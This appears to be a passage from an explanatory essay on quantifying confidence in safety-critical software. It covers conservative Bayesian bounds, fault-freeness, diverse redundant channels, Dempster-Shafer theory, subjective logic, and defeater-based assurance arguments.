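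For many programs, confidence above 90% that the program is fault-free wouldn't be plausible. Bertolino and Strigini say that large telephone switches and popular word processors have a negligible chance of being fault-free. They think such confidence is plausible for a very simple program, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, if engineers have checked it thoroughly. It can also be plausible for a narrow claim about a larger program, for example that it never deadlocks, if there is a formal proof.

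A single failure refutes the claim that a system is fault-free. The assessor's stated beliefs then put no limit on how often a faulty system might fail, so the worst case they allow is a system that fails almost every time. Strigini and Povyakalo defend letting one failure have this effect, because when a supposedly fault-free product fails, engineers usually withdraw it, find the fault and start a new argument, or show that the fault rarely matters.

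### A complex channel with a simple backup

Fault-freeness also helps with redundancy. Knight and Leveson's experiment had shown that engineers can't simply multiply the failure probabilities of separately written programs. At Sizewell B, either of two systems could shut down the reactor. The main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults, but the backup was hard-wired and much simpler.

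In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) analyse a system that pairs a complex channel with a simple one. Let pA be the chance that the complex channel fails on a demand, and pB the chance that the simple channel contains a fault. Littlewood and Rushby pessimistically assume that a faulty simple channel fails whenever the complex one does. The pair then fails only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is faulty.

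Multiplying the probabilities is correct here, unlike before, because whether the simple channel is faulty doesn't depend on how difficult the demand is. If we know pA and pB, a failure of the complex channel on a particular demand doesn't change the probability that the simple channel is faulty. The chance that both channels fail is therefore at most pA × pB.

In practice the assessor doesn't know either number, and doubts about them may be connected. If the complex channel fails in testing because its developers misunderstood the requirements, the designers of the backup may have misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with a probability C that something common to both channels makes them fail together. The bound becomes

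C + (1 − C) × PA × PB,

where PA and PB are now the assessor's own estimates. They suggest 10^-5 for C, 10^-3 for the complex channel and 10^-2 for the chance of a fault in the simple one, which gives about 2 × 10^-5. Reducing both channel figures to 10^-4 would cut their product to 10^-8, but the total would still be about 10^-5 because of C.

An Airbus A340 flying to London in 2005 shows why C matters. Two of its engines stopped for lack of fuel although there was plenty in other tanks. The aircraft relied on whichever of its two fuel-pump computers seemed healthier, but that one could no longer send commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft used its low-fuel warning only if both computers had failed. The same mistaken test for a healthy computer therefore disabled both the control of the pumps and the warning.

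Littlewood and Rushby also describe an alternative, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", that does not need C. If an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 10^-4 and 90% confident that pB is below 10^-4, they can be at least 85% confident that the system's pfd is below 10^-8. This leaves a 15% doubt. By the basic bound, an assessor who can say nothing about the pfd if the claim is false still has to allow a 15% chance of failure on the first demand.

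In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand…*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a backup that is only "quasi-perfect". This seems useful because an assessor may find it easier to argue that a simple device almost never fails than that it can never fail.

### Confidence built up in service

Because a failure-free record improves the bound, an operator can put a few copies of a system into service first and add more as the record grows. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini call this bootstrapping confidence, and note that industry already introduces critical systems cautiously. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how the three researchers developed the idea for automated vehicles in 2022. At each stage, the operator calculates a lower bound on the chance of operating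 without failure for a limited future period, and uses it to decide how quickly to expand.

Suppose an operator starts with 95% confidence that a system is fault-free and 1,000 clean test flights, and each stage then doubles the total number of flights. At the start of each stage, the chance of a failure during that stage is at most about 1.3%. Ten clean stages would bring the total to just over a million flights.

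Adding up ten stages at 1.3% gives 13%, but the chance of any failure can't be more than 5%, because the operator was 95% sure there was no fault. The sum is too high because each stage's figure assumes the fault that would be worst for that stage, and no single fault can be the worst for every stage. A fault likely to appear between 1,000 and 2,000 flights, for example, would rarely stay hidden for half a million flights.

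Expanding slowly doesn't remove a fault, but if one appears, fewer copies are in service and the operator may have noticed some near misses first. Early passengers still bear more risk than one would expect from the certified number. With the same 95% confidence, the bound for the next flight is about 0.019/n, which is 1.9 × 10^-5 after 1,000 clean flights. After 3.6 million clean flights, the whole life of Bertolino and Strigini's airliner fleet, it is still about 5 × 10^-9.

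### When clean tests stop helping

All of these bounds assume that demands are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) covers the case where the assessor is unsure of this. Its model adds a second unknown to the pfd, the chance that a failure on one demand is followed by a failure on the next. If this chance is higher than the pfd, failures cluster and so do successes. In the extreme case every test has the same result as the first, and a system with a pfd of x passes any number of tests with probability 1 − x.

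One application of the model is to a nuclear protection system with a target probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10^-4. Three hypothetical assessors start out 60%, 63% and 83% confident that the system meets the target. Each also sees a 5% chance that test results cluster and a 5% chance that they tend to alternate. As the system completes more tests without failure, the worst-case confidence of all three rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. The doubt about clustering causes this pattern, while the doubt about alternation makes no visible difference.

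A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose an assessor gives 75% probability to a pfd of 10^-5 and 20% to a pfd just above 10^-4, both with independent tests, and 5% to a pfd just above 10^-4 with tests that all give the same result. Confidence that the system meets the target rises to 90% after 30,000 clean tests, falls to 85% after 100,000 and is below 0.1% after a million. As in Littlewood and Wright's example of clean tests that lower confidence, the record is too good, because a pfd of 10^-5 should have produced about ten failures in a million tests.

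*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, the sequel by the same two researchers, shows that confidence no longer collapses if the assessor's favourable belief is that the system has no fault, because a fault-free system would produce a perfect record. Its example is a reactor protection system that an assessor is 70% confident is fault-free. In the simplified calculation, if the assessor is 75% confident that the system is fault-free, rather than that its pfd is 10^-5, confidence rises towards 94%. It can't go higher because more clean tests can't show whether the system is perfect or the tests are useless.

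If the assessor never expected perfection, a few isolated failures can be reassuring in this model, because they show that the tests don't all give the same result. For a system that should never fail, engineers have to investigate the tests themselves, for example by planting known faults to see whether the test equipment catches them, or by checking that the test demands are as difficult as real ones.

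### Stating more than one belief

An assessor may be able to defend several beliefs, for instance a 60% chance that the pfd is below 10^-5 and a 90% chance that it is below 10^-3. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves the general case, in which the assessor divides the possible pfds into any number of intervals and gives each a probability. The worst prior always concentrates each interval's probability at a single point.

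After a clean run, the worst-case prior puts each interval's probability at the point closest to one particularly harmful pfd. That point is the upper end of intervals below the harmful pfd and the lower end of intervals above it. This generalises the two-point prior, which put the good belief's probability at the top of its range. As the assessor divides the intervals more finely, the worst case approaches the ordinary Bayesian answer for a full prior.

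An assessor who specifies a prior only partly can need many more failure-free demands to reach the same confidence. Salako and Muhammad consider an assessor who wants about 99% confidence that a system will survive its next 46 demands. With a flat prior over the probability of failure on demand (pfd), 4,602 failure-free demands are enough. If the assessor specifies only the probabilities that the flat prior gives to three ranges of pfd (up to 10^-6, from 10^-6 to 10^-4, and above 10^-4), the worst prior consistent with those probabilities requires 46,861.

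The usual advice is to restart the count after a repair. With the flat prior, a restart after one failure would take only 4,602 further clean demands. Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that it is more demanding to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the record and assume the repair changed nothing. The required total is then 9,229 demands, so even if the failure came on the last test of the original run, the system would need 4,627 more. Neither approach covers a repair that makes the program worse.

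After a failure, the assessor also needs to have stated more beliefs beforehand. With only two intervals, the worst prior puts all the probability of the favourable interval at a pfd of exactly zero, which the failure rules out, and the rest at a pfd close to 1. The worst-case chance of surviving future demands is then zero, even after a million successes. Salako and Muhammad argue that this worst case is not too conservative, because the assessor has given no reason to exclude it. They suggest finding evidence for a middle interval, in which the system is very reliable but not perfect.

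### Whether the worst case is a useful answer

Nobody believes that a pfd must be either 10^-5 or 0.00109. In the calculation with clustered tests, the tests mislead only when the system is bad under the worst prior, though a good program could just as easily be tested with faulty equipment. Salako and Muhammad reply that these priors show how bad the answer could be without contradicting anything the assessor has said, and were never meant to describe what the assessor thinks.

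Assuming the worst is a good defence when the result is acceptable. If a system passes under the least favourable prior that a stated belief allows, assessors who share that belief don't need to agree on the rest of the prior. If it fails, they have learned much less, because the system may still be safe. Strigini and Povyakalo admit that pessimism can make a prediction useless. An overly strict test could also keep out a system that is safer than the one it would replace. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* proposes using very conservative results as warnings when someone else has reached a higher figure by looser reasoning.

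Strigini and Povyakalo recommend that an assessor with good reasons for a full prior use it, then calculate the worst case to see how much of the result depends on that prior. Comparing the two numbers seems more useful than either alone. They try this with a prior that treats every pfd of a faulty system as equally likely. After a clean run, this prior is far too optimistic because it gives so little weight to rare faults that a short test would miss, even though it looks pessimistic because it implies that a faulty system will fail half the time on average.

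The word "conservative" can also mislead, because a prior is conservative only for a particular question. For the assessor with 95% confidence that the system has no fault, the prior that gives the lowest chance of surviving as many demands again also gives a 97.5% probability of no fault after the clean run. That 97.5% is not a cautious figure for fault-freeness. If the suspected fault would cause failures only extremely rarely, the clean run provides almost no evidence against it, and the probability stays close to 95%.

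The same problem can arise in the data. Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a car's safety monitor that can fail by braking needlessly or by not braking when it should. An operator's log may count failures without recording their type. Salako and Muhammad find that even a deliberately cautious reading of such a log can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions.

The hardest objection to answer is that the method depends on a starting belief it cannot supply. If that belief is wrong, the bounds calculated from it are unreliable. An assessor who states 95% confidence but could justify only 50% would report at least a 98.7% chance that the system will survive as many demands again as it already has, when the evidence supports only a figure of at least 82.8%.

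Strigini and Povyakalo suggest that a company could base its confidence that a product has no faults on earlier products from the same process that proved fault-free, or on estimates of how many faults there were before checking and what share the checks usually catch. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues take the first approach in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, using the operating experience of similar earlier systems. But even if those systems ran for a long time without showing any faults, nobody can be certain that they had none. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore replace "no fault" with a probability of failure on demand very close to zero, which still gives useful predictions if the period ahead is not too long.

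They acknowledge that the general evidence this requires is not widely available, though some companies may have enough of their own. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, by Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, proposes testing the whole chain of reasoning experimentally, from confidence in fault-freeness to the prediction of failure-free operation. Records of how often accepted claims later proved wrong would also help.

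Until such evidence exists, an assessor who states a confidence of exactly 95% may be claiming more knowledge than they have. Salako and Muhammad suggest that future work could let assessors give a range for each belief, such as 80% to 95%, instead of a single number.

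## Keeping ignorance apart from doubt

A range such as 80% to 95% gives the reader some idea of how much an assessor knows, which a single probability does not. Two assessors might both give a claim a probability of 50%, one because 98 test results split evenly and the other because there are no results. A failed test would hardly change the first assessor's estimate, but it should lower the second's considerably.

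In *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context*, Aven would therefore call food safe only if harm is improbable enough and the knowledge behind that judgment is strong enough. Others have built the distinction into the calculation by assigning separate numbers to lack of evidence and evidence against a claim.

### Belief that stays uncommitted

The statistician Arthur Dempster developed the mathematics of one such method in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer turned it into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book. Shafer (2016) recalls in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* that his idea was that people could assign part of their belief to a group of possibilities without dividing it among the members.

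Bloomfield and Rushby explain Dempster–Shafer theory with a signal light that is red, yellow or green, seen through a noisy sensor. The assessor divides a total "mass" of 1 among the colours and combinations of colours. For example, the assessor might assign 0.5 to red, 0.3 to "red or yellow" and 0.2 to "any of the three". The 0.2 is uncommitted because it is not evidence for any one colour over another.

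Belief in a statement is the total mass on possibilities that guarantee it. Plausibility is 1 minus the belief in its opposite.

| Statement | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 1 |
| Yellow | 0 | 0.5 |
| Green | 0 | 0.2 |
| Red or yellow | 0.8 | 1 |

An assessor who knows nothing puts all the mass on "any of the three", so every colour has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the assessor puts a third of the mass on each colour, so every colour has a belief and a plausibility of a third.

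Dempster's rule combines independent sources. Suppose a second sensor puts 0.4 on green and leaves 0.6 uncommitted, on "any". The assessor multiplies each mass from the first sensor by each mass from the second and assigns the product to the outcomes the two have in common. For example, red (0.5) and "any" (0.6) give 0.3 to red. Pairs with no outcome in common, such as red and green, account for 0.32 of the total. The rule discards this and divides the rest by 0.68, which gives 0.44 to red, 0.26 to "red or yellow", 0.12 to green and 0.18 to "any".

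Shafer traces the simplest case to George Hooper, a seventeenth-century bishop. If two independent witnesses report the same event, and they are reliable with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.9, belief in the event is 1 − 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.995. This calculation uses the "product of doubts", which counted the assessor's prior confidence twice in the section on combining confidence. That problem doesn't arise here because there is no prior. The 0.95 is only the chance that the first witness is reliable, and an unreliable witness's report is not evidence either way. The remaining 0.005 is therefore uncommitted and isn't a probability that the event never happened.

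Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, apply the same formula to safety cases. If tests and formal verification can each fully support a claim on their own, confidences of 0.75 and 0.5 combine to 0.875. They assume that the evidence at the bottom of the argument can't be false, so disbelief there is always zero. This simplifies the arithmetic but loses one of the theory's attractions, which is that it represents evidence against a claim separately.

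### Two doctors who disagree

Lotfi Zadeh devised the best-known objection to Dempster's rule. *Zadeh Example*, a tutorial for the R package dst, works through it. One doctor assigns a belief of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour. Another assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and their beliefs in it multiply to 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 as contradictory and scales 0.0001 up to 1, which makes the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

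Defenders of the rule attribute the result to the inputs. The first doctor ruled out concussion by giving it no mass, and the second ruled out meningitis. If both are right, only the tumour is left. A Bayesian who started with the three diseases equally likely and treated the doctors' figures as independent evidence would reach the same conclusion.

The result changes completely if each doctor admits a little ignorance by moving 0.01 from their favoured diagnosis to "any of the three". Belief in the tumour falls from 100% to 1.5%, and meningitis and concussion get 49% each. The defenders are right about the cause, but the result's sensitivity to such a small change is worrying. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects that users have no theoretical way to decide beforehand when to trust the rule.

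Zadeh and Ralescu (2013), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, propose a test that uses a table with a row for each case and a column for each source. The sources are combinable only if someone could fill in the table, in the proportions each source gives, without a contradiction in any row. The doctors fail this test, but so do the two light sensors, because the second marks 40% of rows green and the first allows green in only 20%. Any two sources that give different probabilities to the same list of separate outcomes would fail. The test seems too strict, since disagreement is a common reason to combine sources.

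Other researchers changed the rule. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* compares several versions on a milder example, in which two sources each give 0.9 to a different option and 0.1 to a third option they share. Dempster's rule makes the third option certain. Ronald Yager's rule gives it 0.01 and leaves 0.99 uncommitted, while Didier Dubois and Henri Prade's rule gives 0.81 to the first two options jointly, without dividing it between them. Both results are more sensible, but an assessor has to justify the choice of rule as well as the evidence.

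### Opinions with three parts

Subjective logic, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed, applies the same idea to claims that are either true or false. An opinion consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1, and a base rate a, the probability the assessor would give without any evidence. To form an opinion from r favourable and s unfavourable observations, the assessor adds a prior weight W, usually 2, to get a total N = r + s + W. The three parts are then shares of that total:

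b = r/N, d = s/N and u = W/N.

The prior weight sets how quickly uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates. To get a single probability, the assessor adds a share of the uncertainty to the belief: b + a × u. With a base rate of 0.5, the formulas give these opinions:

| Favourable, unfavourable | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Probability | Probability after one more failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
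| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 49, 49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 50% | 49.5% |
| 8, 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 90% | 82% |
| 98, 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 | 99% | 98% |

The first two rows show the opinions of the two assessors from the beginning of this section, which agree on 50% but have almost nothing else in common.

Each opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution, a curve that spreads probability over the possible success rates, with parameters r + aW and s + (1 − a)W. Eight successes give Beta(9, 1), which has an average of 90% and puts 95% of its probability on success rates above about 72%. With 98 successes, the curve is Beta(99, 1), which has an average of 99% and 95% of its probability above 97%. With no observations, the curve is flat. So far, subjective logic is Bayesian updating in a different notation, and it does not make up for the shortage of tests.

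*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (May 2026), by Benjamin Herd and three colleagues, extends these opinions to a whole assurance argument by assigning an operator to each kind of link.

| Link in the argument | Operator |
|---|---|
| A claim rests on a premise or an assumption | Conditional deduction, which uses one opinion about the claim if the premise is true and another if it is false |
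| Independent evidence supports the same claim | Cumulative fusion, which pools the evidence and reduces uncertainty |
| A claim needs every subclaim | Multiplication |
| Any one subclaim is enough | Co-multiplication, the equivalent for "or" |

Conditional deduction requires engineers to judge how believable a claim would be if its premise were false, a step that Bloomfield and Rushby's sideclaim rule omits. In their worked example, however, Herd and his colleagues assume total disbelief in every such case, so their results are pessimistic in the same way as the sideclaim rule's.

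The top claim in that example requires two hazards to be under control, and every link has a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05 when its premise is true. With full belief in every piece of evidence, the top claim gets a belief of 0.86 and an uncertainty of 0.14, and all of that uncertainty comes from the links. Weaker evidence gives a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. One branch has no evidence and does not affect the result.

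The 0.14 is hard to interpret. By the formula for u, it corresponds to about 12 observations, but nobody observed the whole system 12 times. The operators also assume independent evidence, and Herd and his colleagues acknowledge that this often fails, for instance when several measurements use the same dataset.

### Updating while the system runs

Operating experience can change these opinions after release. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, tested a way to do this in simulated drives, using software that detects traffic cones around roadworks. In tests before the drives, the software found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which the formulas turn into a belief of 0.956 in a claim about the detector's performance.

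That step confuses the chance that the detector finds a given cone, which is roughly 0.956, with confidence in the claim, which depends on the performance the claim requires. With these counts, a claim that the detector finds at least 90% of such cones would almost certainly be true, and a claim that it finds at least 98% would almost certainly be false.

During the drives, a monitor checks each video frame and records a violation if the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones. Every ten frames, the monitor turns its counts into an opinion and fuses it with the existing one. If fusion were the only step, ten frames that include a violation could raise belief. For example, an assessor with eight successes and no failures has a belief of 0.8. Adding nine good frames and one violation gives 17 successes and one failure, which raises belief to 0.85.

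Herd and Heinemann want every violation to count against the claim immediately, so they add a penalty that moves some belief to disbelief. If the penalty in this example moved a fraction of the belief equal to the window's own disbelief, one twelfth, belief would end at about 0.78. In their simulation, the detector missed several cones, probably because some hid others. Belief dropped when this happened and then recovered slowly.

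They acknowledge that this isn't Bayesian updating. It makes sense as an alarm, since an operator should hear about a violation at once. It is less convincing as a measure of confidence, because it counts the violation twice and depends on the order in which good and bad windows arrive. A Bayesian could also react quickly by allowing that conditions may have changed recently, which would make the latest frames more informative than old ones. Either method would have to deal with the similarity of neighbouring frames, but Herd and Heinemann assume that the windows are independent and leave the correlation between them to future work.

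### True, false or uncertain

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, avoid using numbers for confidence. They object that a number doesn't show how someone arrived at it, and that this information is lost when the number is passed up through an argument. Their method builds on work by Aven and others, who call knowledge strong if the assumptions are very reasonable, experts broadly agree, there is enough reliable data, and the phenomena are well understood.

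Hafver and colleagues adapt these criteria to the claims at the bottom of an assurance case. The evidence must point clearly in one direction, its interpretation must be uncontroversial, and it must come from a trustworthy source and a sound method. Someone must also have looked for counterevidence. If so, engineers label the claim true or false. Otherwise they may treat it as an assumption if somebody can enforce it or detect when it stops holding. They label any other claim uncertain.

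The labels of the subclaims then determine the label of their parent claim. A claim that needs two subclaims is false if either is false, true if both are true, and otherwise uncertain. Hafver and colleagues add a rule for sideclaims. If the sideclaim is true, the parent claim takes the label its subclaims support, and if the sideclaim is false or uncertain, the parent is uncertain. This seems better than treating a sideclaim as another subclaim, because a faulty argument for a claim doesn't make the claim false.

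Their example is a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs of a structure. The top claim is that it detects cracks as well as an expert inspecting the structure up close. There is strong evidence that the tool matches experts when both look at the same photographs. But experts might find more cracks in person than in photographs, and nobody has strong knowledge either way. The sideclaim that connects the two situations is therefore uncertain, and so is the top claim. The engineers are willing to assume that the photographs cover at least the areas planned for close inspection, because they can check this.

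More photographs wouldn't change the label. The engineers would have to compare experts' results in person with their results from photographs. The method is useful because it shows that this comparison is missing, which an average might have hidden behind the good test results.

Labels have drawbacks too. A claim that is almost certain but lacks one independent check gets the same label as a claim nobody has studied. Small doubts about a claim also disappear once engineers accept it. In the earlier argument with 256 independent items at 99% confidence each, the chance that all of them were true was only about 8%. If engineers judged the knowledge behind each item strong enough to label it true, the top claim would also be labelled true under three-valued logic.

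Hafver and colleagues note that one could convert their sideclaim rule into probabilities by assigning 50% to an uncertain claim, but they warn against this because the result would look more precise than the knowledge behind it. They have not yet tested the method on real cases.

### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can reply that an assessor's belief is a distribution over the failure rate, not a single probability. That distribution already separates ignorance from balanced evidence, as the Beta curves show, and Herd and Heinemann concede that probability theory can represent this kind of uncertainty. Suppose one system has passed 8 of 8 tests and another 89 of 98. With a flat prior, both have a 90% chance of passing the next test. But the first has a 47% chance of passing the next ten, compared with 37% for the second, because the first might be nearly perfect.

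Decisions also need a single expected value. Suppose that approving an unsafe system would cause a loss of 100 units, while delaying approval would cause a loss of 5 whether the system is safe or not. An assessor has a belief of 0.8 that it is safe and an uncertainty of 0.2. The expected loss from approval is then anywhere from 0 to 20, which could be more or less than the loss from delay. Subjective logic uses a base rate to turn this range into a single value. The base rate is a prior, and the decision here depends on it. A base rate of 0.5 gives a 90% probability of safety and an expected loss of 10, so the assessor should delay. A base rate of 0.9 gives 98% and an expected loss of 2, so the assessor should approve.

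The counter-reply is that someone has to supply the Bayesian's distribution too. Shafer grants that the Bayesian solution is uncontroversial when people agree on the initial probabilities, but often they have no evidence on which to agree. In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, he illustrates this with an old puzzle about three prisoners, Art, Bob and Carl. Art knows that one of them will be executed and thinks each equally likely. A guard who knows the answer agrees to name one of the other two who will go free, and names Carl.

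Art's chance of execution now depends on how the guard would choose if both Bob and Carl were going free. If the guard would pick at random, Art's chance is still one third. If he would always name Carl, it is one half, and if he would always name Bob, it is zero. Shafer argues that if Art has no idea how the guard would choose, he can't make a good Bayesian argument. An assessor is in a similar position when a manufacturer presents a clean test result without explaining how it chose which results to present.

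Art could report the range from zero to one half, much as the worst-case priors in the previous section give a bound instead of a single answer. Shafer holds that Bayesian and Dempster–Shafer calculations are both arguments that people construct, and that either may fail to persuade. The puzzle supports his view that both are constructed arguments, but it doesn't show that Dempster–Shafer theory is needed, since a range of ordinary probabilities expresses Art's ignorance just as well.

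### Strength of support and soundness

Bloomfield and Rushby object to using Dempster–Shafer theory and subjective logic throughout an assurance case, for a reason separate from other critics' counterexamples. They think using these methods means attempting three assessments at once: whether the argument is logically sound, whether it survives objections, and how strongly the evidence supports it. They would rather keep the three separate and do the calculation last.

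Herd and his colleagues' example with weaker evidence shows the difference. The evidence for one of two alternative safety measures has a disbelief of 0.3. Because either measure would be enough, the disbelief falls to 0.05 in the claim about that hazard and is still 0.05 in the top claim. Bloomfield and Rushby would have the engineers stop at the 0.3 and find out what is wrong. The measure might have a fault that also affects the alternative, and then the calculation's assumption that the two are independent would be false.

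This is a good reason not to let a calculation replace the investigation, but a weaker reason to drop the extra numbers, because engineers could investigate every sizeable disbelief first and still report how much uncertainty remains. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such methods plausible for judging individual pieces of evidence. They object to using them for the reasoning built on that evidence, where they would rather have people look for specific mistakes.

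## The case for removing doubts instead of calculating confidence

In 1620 Francis Bacon proposed that scientists establish a theory by refuting the reasons why it might be false, a method that philosophers call eliminative induction. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, use this method as the basis for a theory of confidence in claims about engineered systems. Under their theory, engineers become more confident in a claim as they find reasons to doubt it and show that those reasons don't hold, without having to estimate how likely the claim is to be true.

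### Three kinds of defeater

A reason for doubt is called a defeater. Goodenough and colleagues explain the three kinds with an argument adapted from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin: Harry was born in Bermuda, and people born in Bermuda are British citizens, so he is a British citizen.

A rebutting defeater attacks the conclusion. If Harry has renounced his citizenship, he isn't British, wherever he was born.

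An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the step from the evidence to the conclusion. For example, if both of Harry's parents were foreigners who had not legally settled in Bermuda, his birth there did not make him British, though he may have become British in some other way.

An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, for example that Harry was really born in London. He could still be a British citizen, but this argument no longer gives a reason to think so.

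Only the rebutting defeater shows that the claim is false, but the other two matter just as much to a regulator, who needs a good reason to believe that a system is safe.

### Counting the doubts that remain

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen turned Bacon's idea into a measure. If engineers have found n reasons for doubt and eliminated i of them, the "Baconian probability" of the claim is i/n. A score of 0/n means nobody has eliminated any doubts yet, not that the claim is false. The fraction can't be simplified, because 2/4 leaves two doubts open and 1/2 leaves only one.

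Goodenough and colleagues consider a program made of four blocks of code and the claim that no block contains an "egregious" error, meaning one that causes a failure every time the block runs. Engineers do a single test, which runs blocks 1, 2 and 4 without a failure.

| Kind of defeater | What might be wrong | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | There is an error in block 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 3 of 4 |
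| Undercutting | A block could run successfully and still contain such an error | 1 of 1 |
| Undermining | The test's pass verdict is wrong, the test ran on a different version, or the record of which blocks ran is wrong | 0 of 3 |
| All | | 4 of 8 |

The definition of an egregious error eliminates the undercutting defeater. The engineers can next address the other four open doubts by running block 3 and checking three facts about the test. In a larger argument, they would combine the lists of doubts for all the subclaims and count any shared doubt once. For example, an unreliable method of judging test results might affect several subclaims.

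### What the count leaves out

Suppose each of the four blocks has a one in a thousand chance of containing such an error. Before the test, the probability that the program has no such errors is 0.999^4, or about 99.6%. After the test, it is 99.9%. Goodenough and colleagues point out that this increase looks small, while their score rises from 0/4 to 3/4. They think the score gives more insight into why the test should increase confidence.

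The two measures agree more closely than they seem to. Doubt fell from about 0.4% to 0.1%, so the test removed three quarters of it. When all the doubts are equally likely, the score is roughly the share of the original doubt that the engineers have removed. The score leaves out how much doubt there was at the start, which a regulator would also need to know.

The count is misleading when some doubts are much more serious than others. If block 3 is new code with a 10% chance of an error, and the other blocks are as before, the same test still scores 3/4 but reduces doubt only from about 10.3% to 10%. Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge that the score should account for how likely or important each defeater is, but leave this to later work. Someone would have to estimate those likelihoods, and the method would then depend on subjective probabilities.

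The count also leaves out doubts that nobody has listed. A team that lists two doubts and eliminates both gets 2/2, the highest possible score. A team that lists twenty and eliminates eighteen gets 18/20, though it has probably learned more about the system. Since each new doubt lowers the score, a team under pressure to report a high score has a reason to stop looking for doubts.

Even for the same program and test, the score depends on how the engineers phrase the argument. The four blocks form two routes, so the engineers could instead claim that neither route contains an error. The test covers one of the two routes, so the score is 1/2 instead of 3/4, even though the same block is untested. Goodenough and colleagues conclude that scores from different arguments can't be compared. A regulator therefore couldn't set a minimum score for approval.

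When a claim needs a degree of certainty, proponents of removing doubts put an ordinary probability inside it, as in "the system is safe with 99.99% probability", and list reasons to doubt the claim. One such doubt might be that the system would fail more than once in 15,000 tests. Once 15,000 successful tests have removed that doubt, another 15,000 would not change the fraction of doubts removed, even though they would be further evidence of a low failure rate. The list of doubts is useful because it shows what work remains, but the fraction adds little to it.

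### A verdict that new information would not change

*The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) proposes a standard that involves no counting. The standard comes from philosophers' attempts to distinguish knowledge from a lucky guess. In an example from Bertrand Russell, Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and believes that it is two. She is right, but only because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Although she had a reason for her true belief, most people would not say she knew the time.

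Some philosophers respond that a belief counts as knowledge only if its justification is indefeasible, meaning that no further fact would undermine it. The fact that the clock had stopped would undermine Alice's justification. Rushby applies the same test to assurance cases. A case is indefeasible if no new information would make us withdraw our belief in it or, more realistically, if we can't imagine any that would.

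Some apparent defeaters turn out to be harmless. Suppose you see Tom Grabit steal a library book, and then his mother tells you that he is away and that his twin was in the library. Her claim would be a good reason to doubt what you saw, except that she has dementia and Tom has no brother. An assurance case can likewise survive an objection if engineers show that the objection is wrong.

To meet this standard, Rushby wants each step in a case's argument to be deductive, so that the parent claim must be true if its subclaims and sideclaim are. If the subclaims only "strongly suggest" the parent claim, the argument has a gap, and there may be a defeater in it. For example, if a system's three parts run one after another and take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds, and passing work between them takes at most 1 millisecond in total, then the system must respond within 10 milliseconds. But engineers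 can't conclude that an aircraft is safe because its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe, since the parts might interact dangerously.

He is less strict about evidence, which is rarely complete. Engineers only have to reduce some doubts far enough, which they can do with more testing or longer reviews. But they have to eliminate any doubt that would make the evidence worthless if true, such as the possibility that the team tested the wrong version of the software.

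One objection is that considering every possible defeater would take too long. Rushby replies that as a case matures, engineers can dismiss most new defeaters quickly because they have already answered similar ones. This seems plausible for familiar systems but less convincing for a new kind of system, where engineers have few earlier answers to draw on.

A harder objection is that nobody can know whether they have thought of everything. Rushby's answer is to make completeness a separate claim, backed by evidence, like the earlier sideclaim about a list of hazards. Reviewers can then examine the doubt, but it remains. If one in twenty similar lists missed a serious hazard, an assessor should still have about 5% doubt about this one.

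Rushby still uses numbers, and he treats removing doubts as a way to justify the starting belief that the calculations need. He wants an indefeasible case to justify at least 90% confidence that the system has no faults, which assessors can then combine with a failure-free record using conservative Bayesian inference. One way to interpret the 90% is that if ten systems passed the same evaluation, at most one would ever suffer a critical failure, though he admits that nobody can demonstrate this definitively.

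### Checking the argument before the number

Bloomfield and Rushby build this standard into Assurance 2.0, their method for writing and assessing assurance cases. Software can check the argument's structure. People then judge whether each step is justified, and reviewers look for defeaters.

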